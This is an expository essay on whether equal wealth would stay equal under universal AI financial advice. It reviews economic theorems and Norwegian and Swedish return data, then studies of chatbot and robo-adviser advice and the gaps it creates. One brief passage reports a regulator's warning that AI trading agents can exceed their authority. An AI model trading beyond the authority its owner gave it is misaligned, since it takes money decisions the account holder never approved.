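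A bold group can get richer as a whole for a long time even as most of its members fall behind, because a few are extremely lucky. Some economists concluded from this that reckless traders could survive in financial markets. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reply that the conclusion depends on assuming an infinite number of traders. With any fixed number, the group's share of wealth eventually approaches zero, though this can take a very long time. Suppose two groups of a million people each toss their own coins, with one group staking everything and the other 44%. By a rough calculation, the bold group would own more in total for about the first 10,000 tosses.

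### Which investors survive

In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley describe a theorem they proved in 1992 that is close to Trammell and Patel's claim. If one trader's way of saving and investing gives the fastest expected growth in share of wealth, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader can get this growth by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing the savings among possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. If rain and sunshine are the only outcomes and rain has a 30% chance, the trader puts 30% of their savings into assets that pay if it rains. Someone who follows a different investment rule can be perfectly rational and still lose everything in the long run.

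A later theorem seems to contradict this. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley prove that under certain conditions a person's attitude to risk has no effect on survival. Only patience and the accuracy of beliefs matter. They combine the two in a survival index:

log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor is the weight a person gives to next year's consumption compared with this year's, and the error is how far the person's probabilities are from the true ones. A higher discount factor raises the index, and a larger error lowers it. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the economy eventually sees their share of wealth shrink toward zero. For example, believing that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time lowers the index by 0.020, about as much as having a discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.98.

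The theorems differ because in the later one people choose how much to save as well as what to buy. Suppose two equally patient people with correct beliefs can insure each other against every event. The cautious one takes a steady income, and the bold one takes more in good years and less in bad years. If the economy's total output stays within fixed limits, neither person's share has to dwindle. Trammell and Patel require everyone to save at the same rate, which rules out this adjustment.

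One of the later theorem's two important conditions is that output must stay within limits. In a growing economy, Blume and Easley's index gains an extra term that favours people whose satisfaction from extra consumption falls off slowly. In the usual economic models these people also tolerate risk best, but Blume and Easley point out that they benefit from their willingness to postpone consumption, not from their tolerance for risk. If machines could expand the economy year after year, Trammell and Patel's prediction would fit it better than the theorem with fixed limits.

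The other condition is that markets must be complete, meaning that people can buy a claim on every possible event. In incomplete markets, a person with wrong beliefs may end up richer than someone with accurate ones. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two traders can buy an asset that doubles their money each period, but one of them believes that it triples it. This trader saves more as a result and ends up with nearly all of the pair's wealth, because the better-informed trader cannot bet against the mistake.

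An excellent adviser would remove the error in beliefs from the index of every client who trusted its advice. Differences in patience would remain, as would differences in risk-taking, except in the special case where markets are complete and output is limited. Nobody would have an advantage if all clients saved at the same rate and chose the same portfolio, but they would need to have the same preferences to do so.

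### Risks an index fund leaves in place

Some people, most clearly business owners, can't put all their wealth into an index fund, however good the advice. Fargione and colleagues note that about one in nine Americans is self-employed and that successful entrepreneurs often keep most of their wealth in their own companies. An adviser might correct some owners' overconfidence, but advice doesn't remove other owners' desire to keep control or their need to hold a large stake to show outside investors that they believe in the business.

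Fargione and colleagues simulated 100,000 entrepreneurs with equal talent and equal starting capital. Each year, every entrepreneur reinvested everything and drew a random return that was independent of earlier returns. Chance alone concentrated the wealth until a tiny fraction of the entrepreneurs owned nearly all of it. In their high-risk example, the share of the richest 1% reached 40% after 50 years and 90% after 150. The paper gives the variance of returns as 0.3, but its own formula produces these figures only if 0.3 is the standard deviation. At that level of risk, the Gini coefficient would reach 0.75 after 30 years, the same as Trammell and Patel's figure for American wealth today.

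Wealth still concentrated when the model included good and bad years for the whole economy, and dividing estates between two children made little difference. Wealth concentrated faster when success in one year made success in the next more likely. Concentration also slowed the economy's likely growth, because total output came to depend on the luck of a few owners.

The simulation assumes that entrepreneurs spend exactly what they earn from work and have all their wealth at risk in one business. Its result is therefore closer to an upper limit on inequality among ordinary savers than a forecast of it. But somebody would still have to start and run companies, and the simulation shows that equal talent and equal capital would not keep those people equally wealthy.

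A home is another large, undiversified investment, because the owner bears the risk of one building in one neighbourhood. Trammell and Patel estimate that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly their own homes. An adviser could suggest renting and investing the money instead, but many people would have good reasons to refuse, such as wanting to stay near a school or not wanting a landlord.

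When a person invests also matters. If one person buys into a fund just before a 30% fall and another invests the same amount just after it, the second stays 43% richer for as long as they both hold it. In the thought experiment everyone receives the endowment on the same day, so timing doesn't affect the first investment, but it does affect later savings from wages and the savings of people born after the division. Suppose two people each put the same sum into the same fund for 30 years, but one starts ten years later. If yearly returns are independent and vary as they did between 1871 and 2009, there is an even chance that one will end up at least 1.7 times as rich as the other.

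## Why some people earn higher returns than others

An investor's good and bad luck partly cancel out over time, but the effect of a lasting advantage in returns keeps growing. Over 40 years, $100,000 grows to about $704,000 at 5% a year and to about $1.03 million at 6%.

Suppose people start with equal wealth and each earns a constant return, but returns differ between people with a standard deviation of s. The spread of their wealth then grows in proportion to the number of years, T, rather than to the square root of T as it does with individual risk, and the Gini coefficient is about erf(sT/2). If s is 1%, the Gini coefficient reaches 0.17 after 30 years, slightly more than individual risk of 5% a year would produce. After 60 years it reaches 0.33, compared with 0.22 from individual risk.

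Economists distinguish two causes of unequal returns besides luck and differences in the risk people take. Type effects come from lasting personal traits, such as skill or a taste for risk. Scale effects come from having more wealth. The categories overlap, since people may take more risk because they are naturally bold or because they have become rich enough to bear a loss.

| Cause | Example | Present on the day of the division? | What an adviser could do |
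|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | One person's company fails and another's thrives | Yes | Spread each client's money widely |
| Risk taken | One person holds shares and another holds deposits | Yes | Equalize returns, if clients accept the same portfolio |
| Type effects | One person finds a bank that pays more interest | Yes | Supply knowledge and attention, but not a talent for running a business |
| Scale effects | One person is rich enough to enter a private fund | No | Share the cost of research and pool small savings |

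### Norway's tax records

The most detailed evidence on lasting differences comes from Norway, where a wealth tax required people to report what they owned. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) used tax records for all taxpayers from 2004 to 2015. To calculate each person's yearly return, they added up the income and gains from everything the person owned, subtracted interest on debt, and divided the result by the value of the person's assets.

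The standard deviation of these returns was 22.1% when Fagereng and colleagues counted every person equally, including many with large debts and few assets, whose interest payments can produce huge negative returns. When they weighted people by wealth, the standard deviation fell to 8.6%, around an average return of 3.8%. The lower figure is probably more relevant to the thought experiment, because nobody in it starts deep in debt.

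Returns differed even within narrow asset classes, including among people who held only safe financial assets. They also differed among people who had put the same share of their money into risky financial assets. Returns on private businesses varied most, with an average of 10.4%, a median of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 52%.

Returns also rose with wealth. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Debt accounts for much of this gap, since people at the 10th percentile owed more than they owned. For financial wealth alone, such as deposits, shares and funds, the corresponding gap was only 1.6 points.

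To separate lasting differences from luck, Fagereng and colleagues modelled each year's return as the sum of three parts:

return = effect of observed characteristics + lasting personal effect + that year's luck

Observed characteristics, including wealth, age, education and the mix of assets, explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding lasting differences between people raised this to half. These differences had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, or 5.2 after correcting for the small number of years. The standard deviation was 50 points for private businesses but 1.3 for financial wealth, so a financial adviser would have most influence where the lasting differences are smallest. Even so, a standard deviation of 1.3 points would raise the Gini coefficient among people who started with equal wealth from zero to about 0.22 in 30 years.

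Bank deposits provide the best evidence that some of these differences come from skill or attention. The Norwegian government insures deposits of up to 2 million kroner, so people with smaller balances are not being paid for risk. Yet after allowing for the size of the balance, the personal effects on deposit interest had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Educated people tended to choose banks that paid more. Fagereng and colleagues think banks also attract customers with high opening rates and then lower them, relying on customers not to switch. Software that moved savings to the highest-paying account could remove most of this difference.

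Children inherited little of their fathers' advantage. If a father's lasting personal effect was one point higher, his child's was only about 0.13 points higher on average. At that rate, an advantage of 5 points would shrink to 0.65 in the next generation and to less than 0.1 in the one after. These personal effects could therefore make some people rich in every generation, but a family would need something else, such as large bequests, to stay rich.

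### Skill or payment for risk?

In *Rich Pickings?*, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020) use Swedish records to offer a different explanation, which is that richer households earn higher returns because they take more risk. They estimated how strongly each household's assets responded to movements in share and property markets, then calculated the long-run return that investors could expect for bearing that much risk. Before subtracting debt, the expected return was 2.2 percentage points above the rate on safe government bills for the poorest tenth of households and 7.9 points above it for the richest 0.01%.

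Bach and colleagues then compared households' returns with those of a passive strategy that took the same market risks. The average difference was less than 0.3 percentage points a year in every wealth group, so the rich showed no special ability to pick investments. They earned more because they took more risk. The richest 0.01% kept 95% of their assets in shares, businesses, commercial property and other risky assets, compared with about 10% for most households in the bottom 70%.

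The two studies disagree partly because they measure returns differently. Fagereng and colleagues calculated the return on a private business mainly from its accounts and its value for tax purposes, while Bach and colleagues inferred it from similar companies on the stock market. Norwegian households also own few shares, so market risk explains less of their returns. And Bach and colleagues argue that averaging a person's returns over a few years cannot reliably separate skill from luck.

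Fagereng and colleagues object that the Swedish method misses good and bad timing, because it assigns the same expected return to everyone who holds an asset, however long they hold it. In Norway, the stock market returned 11.2 percentage points a year more than government bills between 2005 and 2015, but households earned only 5.4 points more on their shares because they bought near the peak and sold near the bottom in 2008–2009.

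Differences in returns on bank deposits are hard to explain as payment for risk, so some lasting differences in skill are probably real. But the Swedish explanation, that the rich earn more because they take more risk, is convincing for most of their advantage. An adviser could therefore do less to equalize returns, because good advice can correct ignorance about bank accounts without making everyone want the same amount of risk.

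Bach and colleagues also studied twins, who share their upbringing and some or all of their genes. Twins tended to have similar expected returns, which suggests a type effect. But the richer twin in a pair also tended to have the higher expected return, and the link between wealth and expected return was as strong within pairs as in the whole population. So wealth itself seems to matter too, although some twins might have become richer because they invested more boldly.

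The very richest Swedes had high average returns but did not typically grow richer faster. About two thirds of the risk in their assets was individual, mostly from private companies. This kind of risk lowers long-run growth, so the expected growth rate of the richest 0.01% was 3.0 points above the safe rate, compared with 3.1 for households just below the median. Households just inside the richest 1% had the highest expected growth rate, at 4.7 points above the safe rate. Many of the largest fortunes probably belong to people whose big gambles succeeded.

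### Returns and the largest fortunes

Bach and colleagues examined how much returns affect the concentration of wealth by calculating what would have happened if each household had earned its actual return but all had saved the same fraction of their wealth. The richest 1%'s share of wealth would have risen by 0.41 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2007. It actually rose by 0.32 points a year, and the correlation between the predicted and actual yearly changes was 0.98.

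This finding concerns changes over seven years, though, and asset prices can change much faster than people's saving. In *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) followed Norwegian households from 1993 to 2019 to find out how the richest 0.1% came to own so much more than the median household. For people aged 45 to 64, they attributed 36% of the gap to higher saving rates, 31% to inheritances, 28% to returns and 5% to labour income.

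A quarter of these very rich households, the "New Money", began with negative wealth on average. They became rich through high earnings and exceptionally high saving and returns. Labour income's 5% share probably understates its role, since people need a high income to save a lot.

On these figures, an adviser that equalized everyone's returns would directly remove a little over a quarter of the gap. It might remove more over several generations, because high returns also increase what people leave to their children. Equal starting wealth would remove inherited advantages, but new bequests could create them again.

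### How wealth itself raises returns

Research has a fixed cost. Suppose an investor can raise their annual return by one percentage point by paying $2,000 a year for analysis. Someone with $100,000 would gain only $1,000, less than the fee, while someone with $10 million would gain $100,000. Minimum investments have a similar effect. A private fund that accepts nothing below $1 million excludes a person with $100,000, however well informed they are. Banks may also pay higher rates on larger sums. In the Norwegian data, doubling a deposit raised its interest rate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

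An AI adviser with a million clients could divide the cost of research among them and combine their savings to meet minimum investment requirements. It would need permission to pool their money, which goes beyond giving advice.

Scale effects would be absent on the first day, because everyone could afford the same research and would meet or miss the same minimums. They would appear only after luck, saving or something else had made some people richer than others. A small gap might not be enough. If one lucky year left one person with $125,000 and another with $85,000, neither could profitably buy the $2,000 analysis. But someone who eventually passed $200,000 could, and would then pull further ahead.

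In Norway, where wealth is already unequal, Fagereng and colleagues estimate that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of net worth raises a person's return by 11 percentage points, after accounting for lasting differences between people. This estimate of the scale effect would not apply to a nearly equal society, where someone at the 90th percentile might be only slightly richer than someone at the 10th.

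### Access to private companies

Trammell and Patel think private companies will keep returns higher for the rich than for the poor. New firms often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, and most of the gains then go to founders, early employees and large private investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

They connect this rise with the growing importance of intangible assets, such as proprietary technology. Outsiders find it hard to judge what a secret technology is worth, and publishing the details could destroy some of its value. Small investors who can't investigate the firm offer less for its shares than large investors who can, so the firm has a reason to stay private.

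Trammell and Patel concede that AI could reverse the trend by making intangible assets easier to price or by pooling small savings. Ordinary investors already have some indirect access to private companies through public ones such as Microsoft, which owns a stake in OpenAI. They describe a race between financial technology and the trends that favour private ownership. Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap will disappear, and doubt even more that the poor will ever earn higher returns than the rich.

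Better analysis would not help an adviser that was not allowed to see a company's confidential information. An adviser representing millions of people might gain access by promising confidentiality, as large private investors do. It would then have to invest for its clients without telling them everything it knew.

The evidence that access to private investments raises returns is weaker than it first appears. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns from 1980 to 2010. Piketty attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Bach and colleagues found a similar pattern among American charitable foundations, but exposure to the stock market fully explained it. They also did not find that Swedish private companies earned more than their risk would justify.

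An equal start would also give companies less reason to stay private. Trammell and Patel point out that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to pay the costs of going public to reach "everyone else's nickels". After an equal division, ordinary people would own all the money, so a growing company would have to raise it from them. Founders and early employees could still become much richer than everyone else, and then be the next generation's large private investors.

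### Investment plans that people cannot sell

Making an investment plan takes the same work whether the sum is small or large. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, ask what follows if people can reuse their own plans on any sum but cannot sell them. They give the example of a person who could raise their return by five percentage points by researching investments full time. This would earn them an extra $50 million a year on $1 billion, but only $500 on $10,000, far less than an ordinary job would pay.

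In their model, households differ only in their starting wealth. Each divides its time between working for a wage and managing its own capital:

income = p(e) × R × k + (1 − e) × w

k is the household's capital, w is the full-time wage and e is the fraction of time spent on management. R is what each dollar of capital yields under full-time management, including the original dollar. p(e) is the fraction of that yield the household obtains, which rises with e and reaches 1 under full-time management. Richer households spend more time on management because a higher return is worth more to them.

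In the model, a society that starts with unequal wealth can end up with two classes. A small minority owns all the capital and manages it full time, while the majority works and owns nothing. As the rich accumulate capital, its return falls until they choose to keep their wealth constant. People who manage their capital part time earn a lower return, so they gradually spend what they have.

In the model, a smaller advantage from managing one's own money leads to more inequality in the long run. If full-time management adds five percentage points to the return, someone with a $50,000 job needs at least $1 million before it is worth quitting. If it adds only half a point, they need $10 million. Automated advisers and cheap index funds shrink the advantage by raising the returns of people who don't manage their own money, so the model ends up with fewer and richer capital owners in the long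 run.

Equality can also last in the model, but only if managed investments don't earn much more than unmanaged ones. With a discount factor of 0.96, unmanaged capital would earn about 4.2% in an equal economy. Under Best and Dogra's condition, equality could not last if full-time managers earned more than about 8.4%. Even below that limit, equality can break down if a few people become rich enough to manage their capital full time. They accumulate more, the return falls, and the rest begin to spend their savings.

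If AI advice were exactly as good as full-time management for everyone, p would equal 1 however little time people spent managing their capital. Nobody would gain from managing their own, and any distribution of wealth could last, including an equal one. If the advice fell slightly short, a few rich people could still gain from managing their own capital, and the eventual inequality could be extreme.

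This is a serious problem for the argument that equality would last, but it may take a very long time to matter. If everyone started with equal wealth, nobody would be rich enough to exploit a tiny advantage until something else had made them so. Best and Dogra also can't rule out that better financial services would reduce inequality in the short term. And their model leaves out luck and assumes that households are equally patient and live forever, so its division into two classes is much more extreme than a real economy would produce.

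AI could also undermine the assumption that people cannot sell plans. Best and Dogra make this assumption because buyers might pass a plan on for free and can't easily tell careful research from careless work, and because a plan made for one business may not suit another. An adviser available to everyone could give all its clients the same plan at almost no extra cost. If the plan exploited a mispriced share, so many people would follow it that the profit would disappear, and everyone would earn roughly the market return. But plans for running a particular company would still mostly benefit its owners.

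### When cheaper information favours the rich

The effect of financial technology also depends on which cost it reduces. *Who Benefits from Financial Innovation?* (Mihet, 2020) models investors with different amounts of wealth who decide whether to pay a fixed cost to enter the stock market. Those who enter can invest without special information or pay a further cost to find a skilled fund, which buys information about the companies.

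Lowering the cost of entering the stock market reduces inequality in this model, because more people can earn the higher returns on shares. Lowering the cost of information increases it. Skilled funds learn more and charge less, so more rich investors use them. Their money pushes up share prices, which lowers the returns for uninformed investors. Some of the poorest investors then leave the market because their returns no longer cover the cost of entry. Making skilled funds easier to find also drives some of these investors out.

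The proportion of US households owning shares rose until about 2001 and then declined, so Mihet argues that cheaper entry to the stock market mattered more than cheaper information before that date and less after it. It isn't clear that the decline has continued, because Trammell and Patel report that the share of Americans without any stock has been falling, though it was still 42% in 2022. Mihet's model also covers only one period, so it can't show how wealth would change over decades.

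The harm in Mihet's model arises because only some investors buy the information. If the same adviser informed everyone, the rich would have no uninformed investors to outcompete. But if people could buy better analysis on top of the common advice, cheaper analysis could again help the rich most.

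## What AI financial advice does to these differences

An AI adviser can equalize returns only if people consult it, get similar answers and act on them. Researchers have studied these steps with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and with robo-advisers, older services that use fixed rules to choose each client's mix of investments.

### A lifetime of advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write to a chatbot in their own words. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between shares and safer assets. About half had recently used AI for financial advice or information.

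Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated 1,000 lives. For each simulated person at each age from 22 to 89, they took a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures, and submitted it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the answer into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's wages, job losses and investment returns at random.

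Nearly all the people who followed this advice came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Among the real respondents, a third owned no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000. So the advice would remove one large difference in risk-taking between people, whether they own shares at all. But people would have to keep following it, because a single round of advice would raise share ownership by only 5–10 percentage points.

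The advice also depended on who was asking. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with prompts from one group at a time, keeping wages, job losses and market returns the same. Prompts from people who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60, on average, than prompts from people with perfect scores, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares. Prompts from people new to AI advice led to 5.7% less wealth than prompts from experienced users, mainly because it recommended saving less. Prompts from women led to 4.1% less wealth than prompts from men.

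Choukhmane and colleagues tested why men and women got different advice by adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. In a given year, GPT-5.2 recommended that women whose prompts were labelled female put 1.50 percentage points less in diversified share funds than men whose prompts were labelled male. Differences in what men and women wrote accounted for 0.96 points of this gap, and this part appeared whichever label the prompt carried. The other 0.54 points came from the model giving different answers to the same words when the label changed. Labels for race had no detectable effect.

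So users accounted for about two thirds of this gap and the model for one third. The experiment measured only one year's recommendation, and Choukhmane and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how much each contributes to the lifetime gap. Vereckey's summary of the research for MIT Sloan, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, still applies the same split to the gap in wealth at 60.

### The same client, different advice

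A person can also get different advice by asking the same question twice. When Choukhmane and colleagues submitted each respondent's prompts five times, the recommended share of wealth in equities had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points for the median respondent.

Different chatbots can also give the same person different advice. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each choose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares for 1,000 invented clients. All three chose the same portfolio for 72.9% of the clients. GPT and Gemini agreed on 94.2%, so most of the disagreement involved Claude, which chose a riskier portfolio than GPT for 253 clients and a safer one for only three. For example, GPT and Gemini recommended less in shares to people saving for education than to people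 saving for retirement, while Claude recommended more.

These disagreements were mostly systematic. In 83–92% of cases, each model gave the same client the same answer all five times. Two people with identical finances and wishes could therefore hold different portfolios for decades because they subscribed to different chatbots.

What people ask for can matter even more. Chatbots that recommend diversified funds to someone dividing up their savings give quite different advice when asked for stocks. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several chatbots. The portfolios were undiversified, and the chatbots chose companies mainly by how much media attention they received. The portfolios earned no statistically significant extra return after allowing for the kinds of stocks they contained. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and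 Grok, the four chatbots in the study, each recommended only a small number of assets, according to ThinkAdvisor's *chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026).

### How much inequality unequal advice would cause

Choukhmane and colleagues compare the average wealth of different groups but give no Gini coefficient for their simulated population. That coefficient would reflect unequal wages as well as advice. To isolate the effect of advice, the table below assumes that people start with equal wealth and neither add to it nor spend it. Shares again have the historical return and risk of the S&P 500, and safe assets earn 1%.

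| How the advice differs | Gini coefficient after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Everyone asks the same question every year, and the answer varies by chance | about 0.04 |
| Everyone asks once and keeps the first answer | about 0.05 |
| Half the population holds 30% in shares and half holds 60% | about 0.12 |
| Everyone holds a different set of ten stocks | about 0.56 |

The first two rows use the 6.5-point variation between repeated answers. The third uses two portfolios from the Bond University study, one cautious and one balanced. With typical luck, $100,000 would grow over 30 years to about $240,000 in the cautious portfolio and about $380,000 in the balanced one.

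The last row uses the single-stock risk from Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, where yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 82%. An investor who spread their money over ten such stocks would still face individual risk of around 20% a year. This is probably too high for the stocks chatbots recommend, because chatbots favour large companies, which tend to be less volatile.

The gap between people new to AI advice and experienced users would create little inequality by comparison. If half the population had 5.7% less wealth than the other half, the Gini coefficient would be 0.01. That gap is worth correcting, but it would leave wealth far more equal than in the United States, where the coefficient is 0.75. Stock-picking could bring back much more inequality.

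A chatbot's stock picks would make wealth unequal only if people held different stocks. If it gave everyone the same ten stocks on the same day, they would all earn the same returns and the Gini coefficient would stay at zero, although everyone would be taking a needless risk. But media attention moves from company to company, so people who asked in different months would probably hold different stocks.

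### Do people follow the advice?

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation, chosen at random, and could revise their choices.

On average, the final portfolios differed by 37% as much as the two recommendations did. About a fifth of the participants changed nothing. Nearly all the others moved towards the recommendation, but only about halfway. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference. Participants who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was clearly better made changes just as large as other people's, but followed the recommendation less closely. The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably improving their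 return for that risk. Models from spring 2024 wrote both recommendations, so this last result is weak evidence about the quality of advice today. People's reluctance to follow advice may have changed less.

If everyone received the same recommendation and moved 37% of the way towards it, 63% of the original difference between any two portfolios would remain. If they did this every year, about 10% would remain after five years. But Choi and colleagues gave advice only once, and people who ignored it the first time might go on ignoring it.

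A French study, *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026), followed real savers for longer. It examined a robo-adviser that a large asset manager introduced into workplace savings plans in 2017. The robo-adviser proposed a portfolio and alerted savers if their holdings later moved too far from it, but savers could ignore both the proposal and the alerts.

The service most helped the users who had been earning the lowest returns. Users who had been earning 0.2% a year gained about 6 percentage points, while users who had been earning 8.7% gained about 1.2. Bianchi and Brière estimate that the service reduced the gap in returns between rich and poor investors by 37% and the gap between old and young investors by 74%.

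The robo-adviser also created a gap in returns between men and women. Before the service began, women's returns were about the same as men's or slightly higher; afterwards, men's were 0.48 percentage points higher. The robo-adviser based its proposals on each saver's investment horizon, financial knowledge and stated tolerance for risk, not on gender. But it rated women as less tolerant of risk, even though they had previously held about as many shares as men. Women were also less likely to sign up when it proposed more shares.

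By November 2018, only 14,635 of the 646,884 employees with access to the service, or about 2%, had subscribed. Bianchi and Brière studied people who had subscribed or begun to sign up, so the effect on inequality among all employees was probably much smaller than their estimates for this group.

### Delegating the decisions

Under delegation, a service buys and sells for its clients. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence from an AI-powered investment adviser that the more clients intervened, the worse their results were for the risk they took. This is only a correlation, but it supports delegation.

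*Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) studied Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser that manages portfolios entirely by algorithm. Wealthfront gives the same portfolio to all clients with the same demographic profile and attitude to risk. These portfolios were much better diversified than the ones investors managed for themselves and had an expected return 2 percentage points higher.

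When Wealthfront cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500, the share of its clients who came from the second and third fifths of the American wealth distribution rose from about 15% to about 31%. People in those two fifths had roughly $1,000 to $42,000 each. Participation by the poorest fifth did not change. In Reher and Sokolinski's model, even $500 is more than people in the poorest fifth want to put into risky assets.

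Dividing wealth equally would remove this barrier, at least at first, because everyone in a rich country would receive far more than $500. But clients would still have to choose to delegate, and their answers about risk would still affect their portfolios.

The newest products let AI agents trade on people's accounts, but many of them still leave the judgement to the customer. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the American broker Robinhood is offering agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can tell an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock, or to look for opportunities overnight. Customers approve each order by default, but they can let an agent trade without approval from a separate account (*Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*, PYMNTS, 2026).

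Other firms set different limits:

- The German firm Scalable Capital lets ChatGPT, Claude and Grok prepare trades, but customers must approve them and the AI cannot withdraw money, as Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, reports.
- The American broker Charles Schwab is testing a connection for traders' own AI models that bars them from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*.
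- The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets AI assistants trade and make payments within limits that users set. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) also reports a warning from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, that trading agents can exceed their authority.

An agent that carries out whatever its owner asks could make returns less equal. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, says the company wants to be the best place for "active traders". Roberts reports that by late September about 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. That is around 200 transactions per account per day, far more than the very few needed to buy and hold an index fund, though some may not have been trades.

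Customers of Robinhood also don't all get the same adviser. The least powerful OpenAI model Robinhood offers is free until the end of the year, but customers pay for the others based on how much they use them.

### What better models could fix

Some faults come from the models. When a simulated person lost their job and about half their income, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about half too, even if the person had plenty of savings. It also rarely recommended rebalancing, which means buying and selling to restore the intended mix of assets after prices move. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra still had both faults. But rebalancing is easy to automate, and robo-advisers already do it.

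Models can also fail to apply a principle they have learned. Hong describes an experiment in which the investment firm Elm Wealth showed four chatbots old front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* and let them bet on how markets had moved. Claude did better than human players in 76% of about 200 sessions, and ChatGPT in 63%. But although the chatbots had learned the Kelly rule, they bet far too much, taking stock positions that averaged 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a 9% move against them would wipe out all their capital, and the American market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. A fixed limit on borrowing would prevent the worst of these losses.

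Other faults seem to come from how users write their prompts. Taha Choukhmane told Vereckey, "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is." When the researchers wrote a detailed prompt, GPT-5.2 gave better advice about spending after a job loss, though it still rarely recommended rebalancing. They expect users' questions to keep limiting the quality of advice even as models improve.

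This may be too pessimistic. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 saw one message at a time, remembered nothing from earlier years and could not ask questions. A better adviser could look up a client's savings and ask about whatever was missing, but missing facts were not the main problem. Adding each simulated person's full financial details to the ordinary prompts hardly changed the advice after a job loss. The researchers' own prompt also described the economic environment and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. A provider could include those instructions for every client, however badly the client writes.

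Better models would have less effect on clients who understand the advice and reject it, or who want less risk than other people. To make these clients' returns equal to everyone else's, an adviser would have to overrule their choices.

### Why advice cannot help everyone beat the market

However good the adviser is, its clients cannot all earn more than the average investor. The economist William Sharpe set out the reason in a short 1991 article, "The Arithmetic of Active Management". Investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return, counting each dollar equally, is the market's return. People who hold index funds earn that return. Everyone else, taken together, must therefore earn it too:

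market return = p × market return + (1 − p) × average return of active investors

Here p is the share of the market that index funds hold, and active investors are people who try to pick better investments. For any p below 1, the equation holds only if the average active return equals the market return. If the market returns 5% and half of the active money earns 8%, the other half earns 2%. Active investors also pay more for research and trading, so after costs they earn less than index investors on average.

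If everyone started with equal wealth, attempts to beat the market would make wealth less equal without raising the average return. An adviser with better information could help a few clients at other people's expense, but it couldn't do this for everyone at once. The best advice it could give to all its clients would therefore be close to "hold the whole market".

Sharpe's arithmetic still allows some gains from better advice. People who hold only a few stocks can diversify to remove the risk specific to those companies, without anyone else having to take it on. If better analysis steered money towards more productive companies, the market's own return could rise. Someone who moves savings from a bank deposit into shares can also expect a higher return, at higher risk. But if everyone did this at once, they would bid up share prices and lower the returns later buyers could expect.

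Universal indexing raises another problem, because somebody has to work out what companies are worth. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in their 1980 paper "On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets" that prices cannot reflect all available information if gathering it costs money. If they did, investors could learn everything from prices for free, and nobody who paid for research would recover the cost. Research would stop, prices would become less accurate, and research would become profitable again. The market settles where prices are just inaccurate enough for investors to recover what they spend on research.

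This need not make equal people unequal. If research costs an investor $2,000, it should add about $2,000 to their risk-adjusted gains before costs, so investors who do research and those who don't end up equally well off on average. Once wealth is unequal, though, the scale effects in the previous section return.

AI makes research cheaper, so asset prices should become more accurate and the profits from research should shrink, though they can't disappear while research still costs something. An adviser that gave its findings to every client at once would struggle to fund its research from trading profits, because prices would adjust before most clients had traded. It would have to charge everyone a fee, or rely on prices set by specialist traders who do their own research. Those traders would need to earn enough to cover their costs, and the luckiest or most skilful could become much richer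 than everyone else.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A common adviser could also spread its errors to everyone. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolio recommendations for ten fictional clients with those of 190 professional advisers. The chatbots recommended more cautious portfolios, which would leave clients with about 1–7% less wealth after 20 years. Baeckström and Matkovskyy think this shared caution could cause herding, in which many investors make the same moves.

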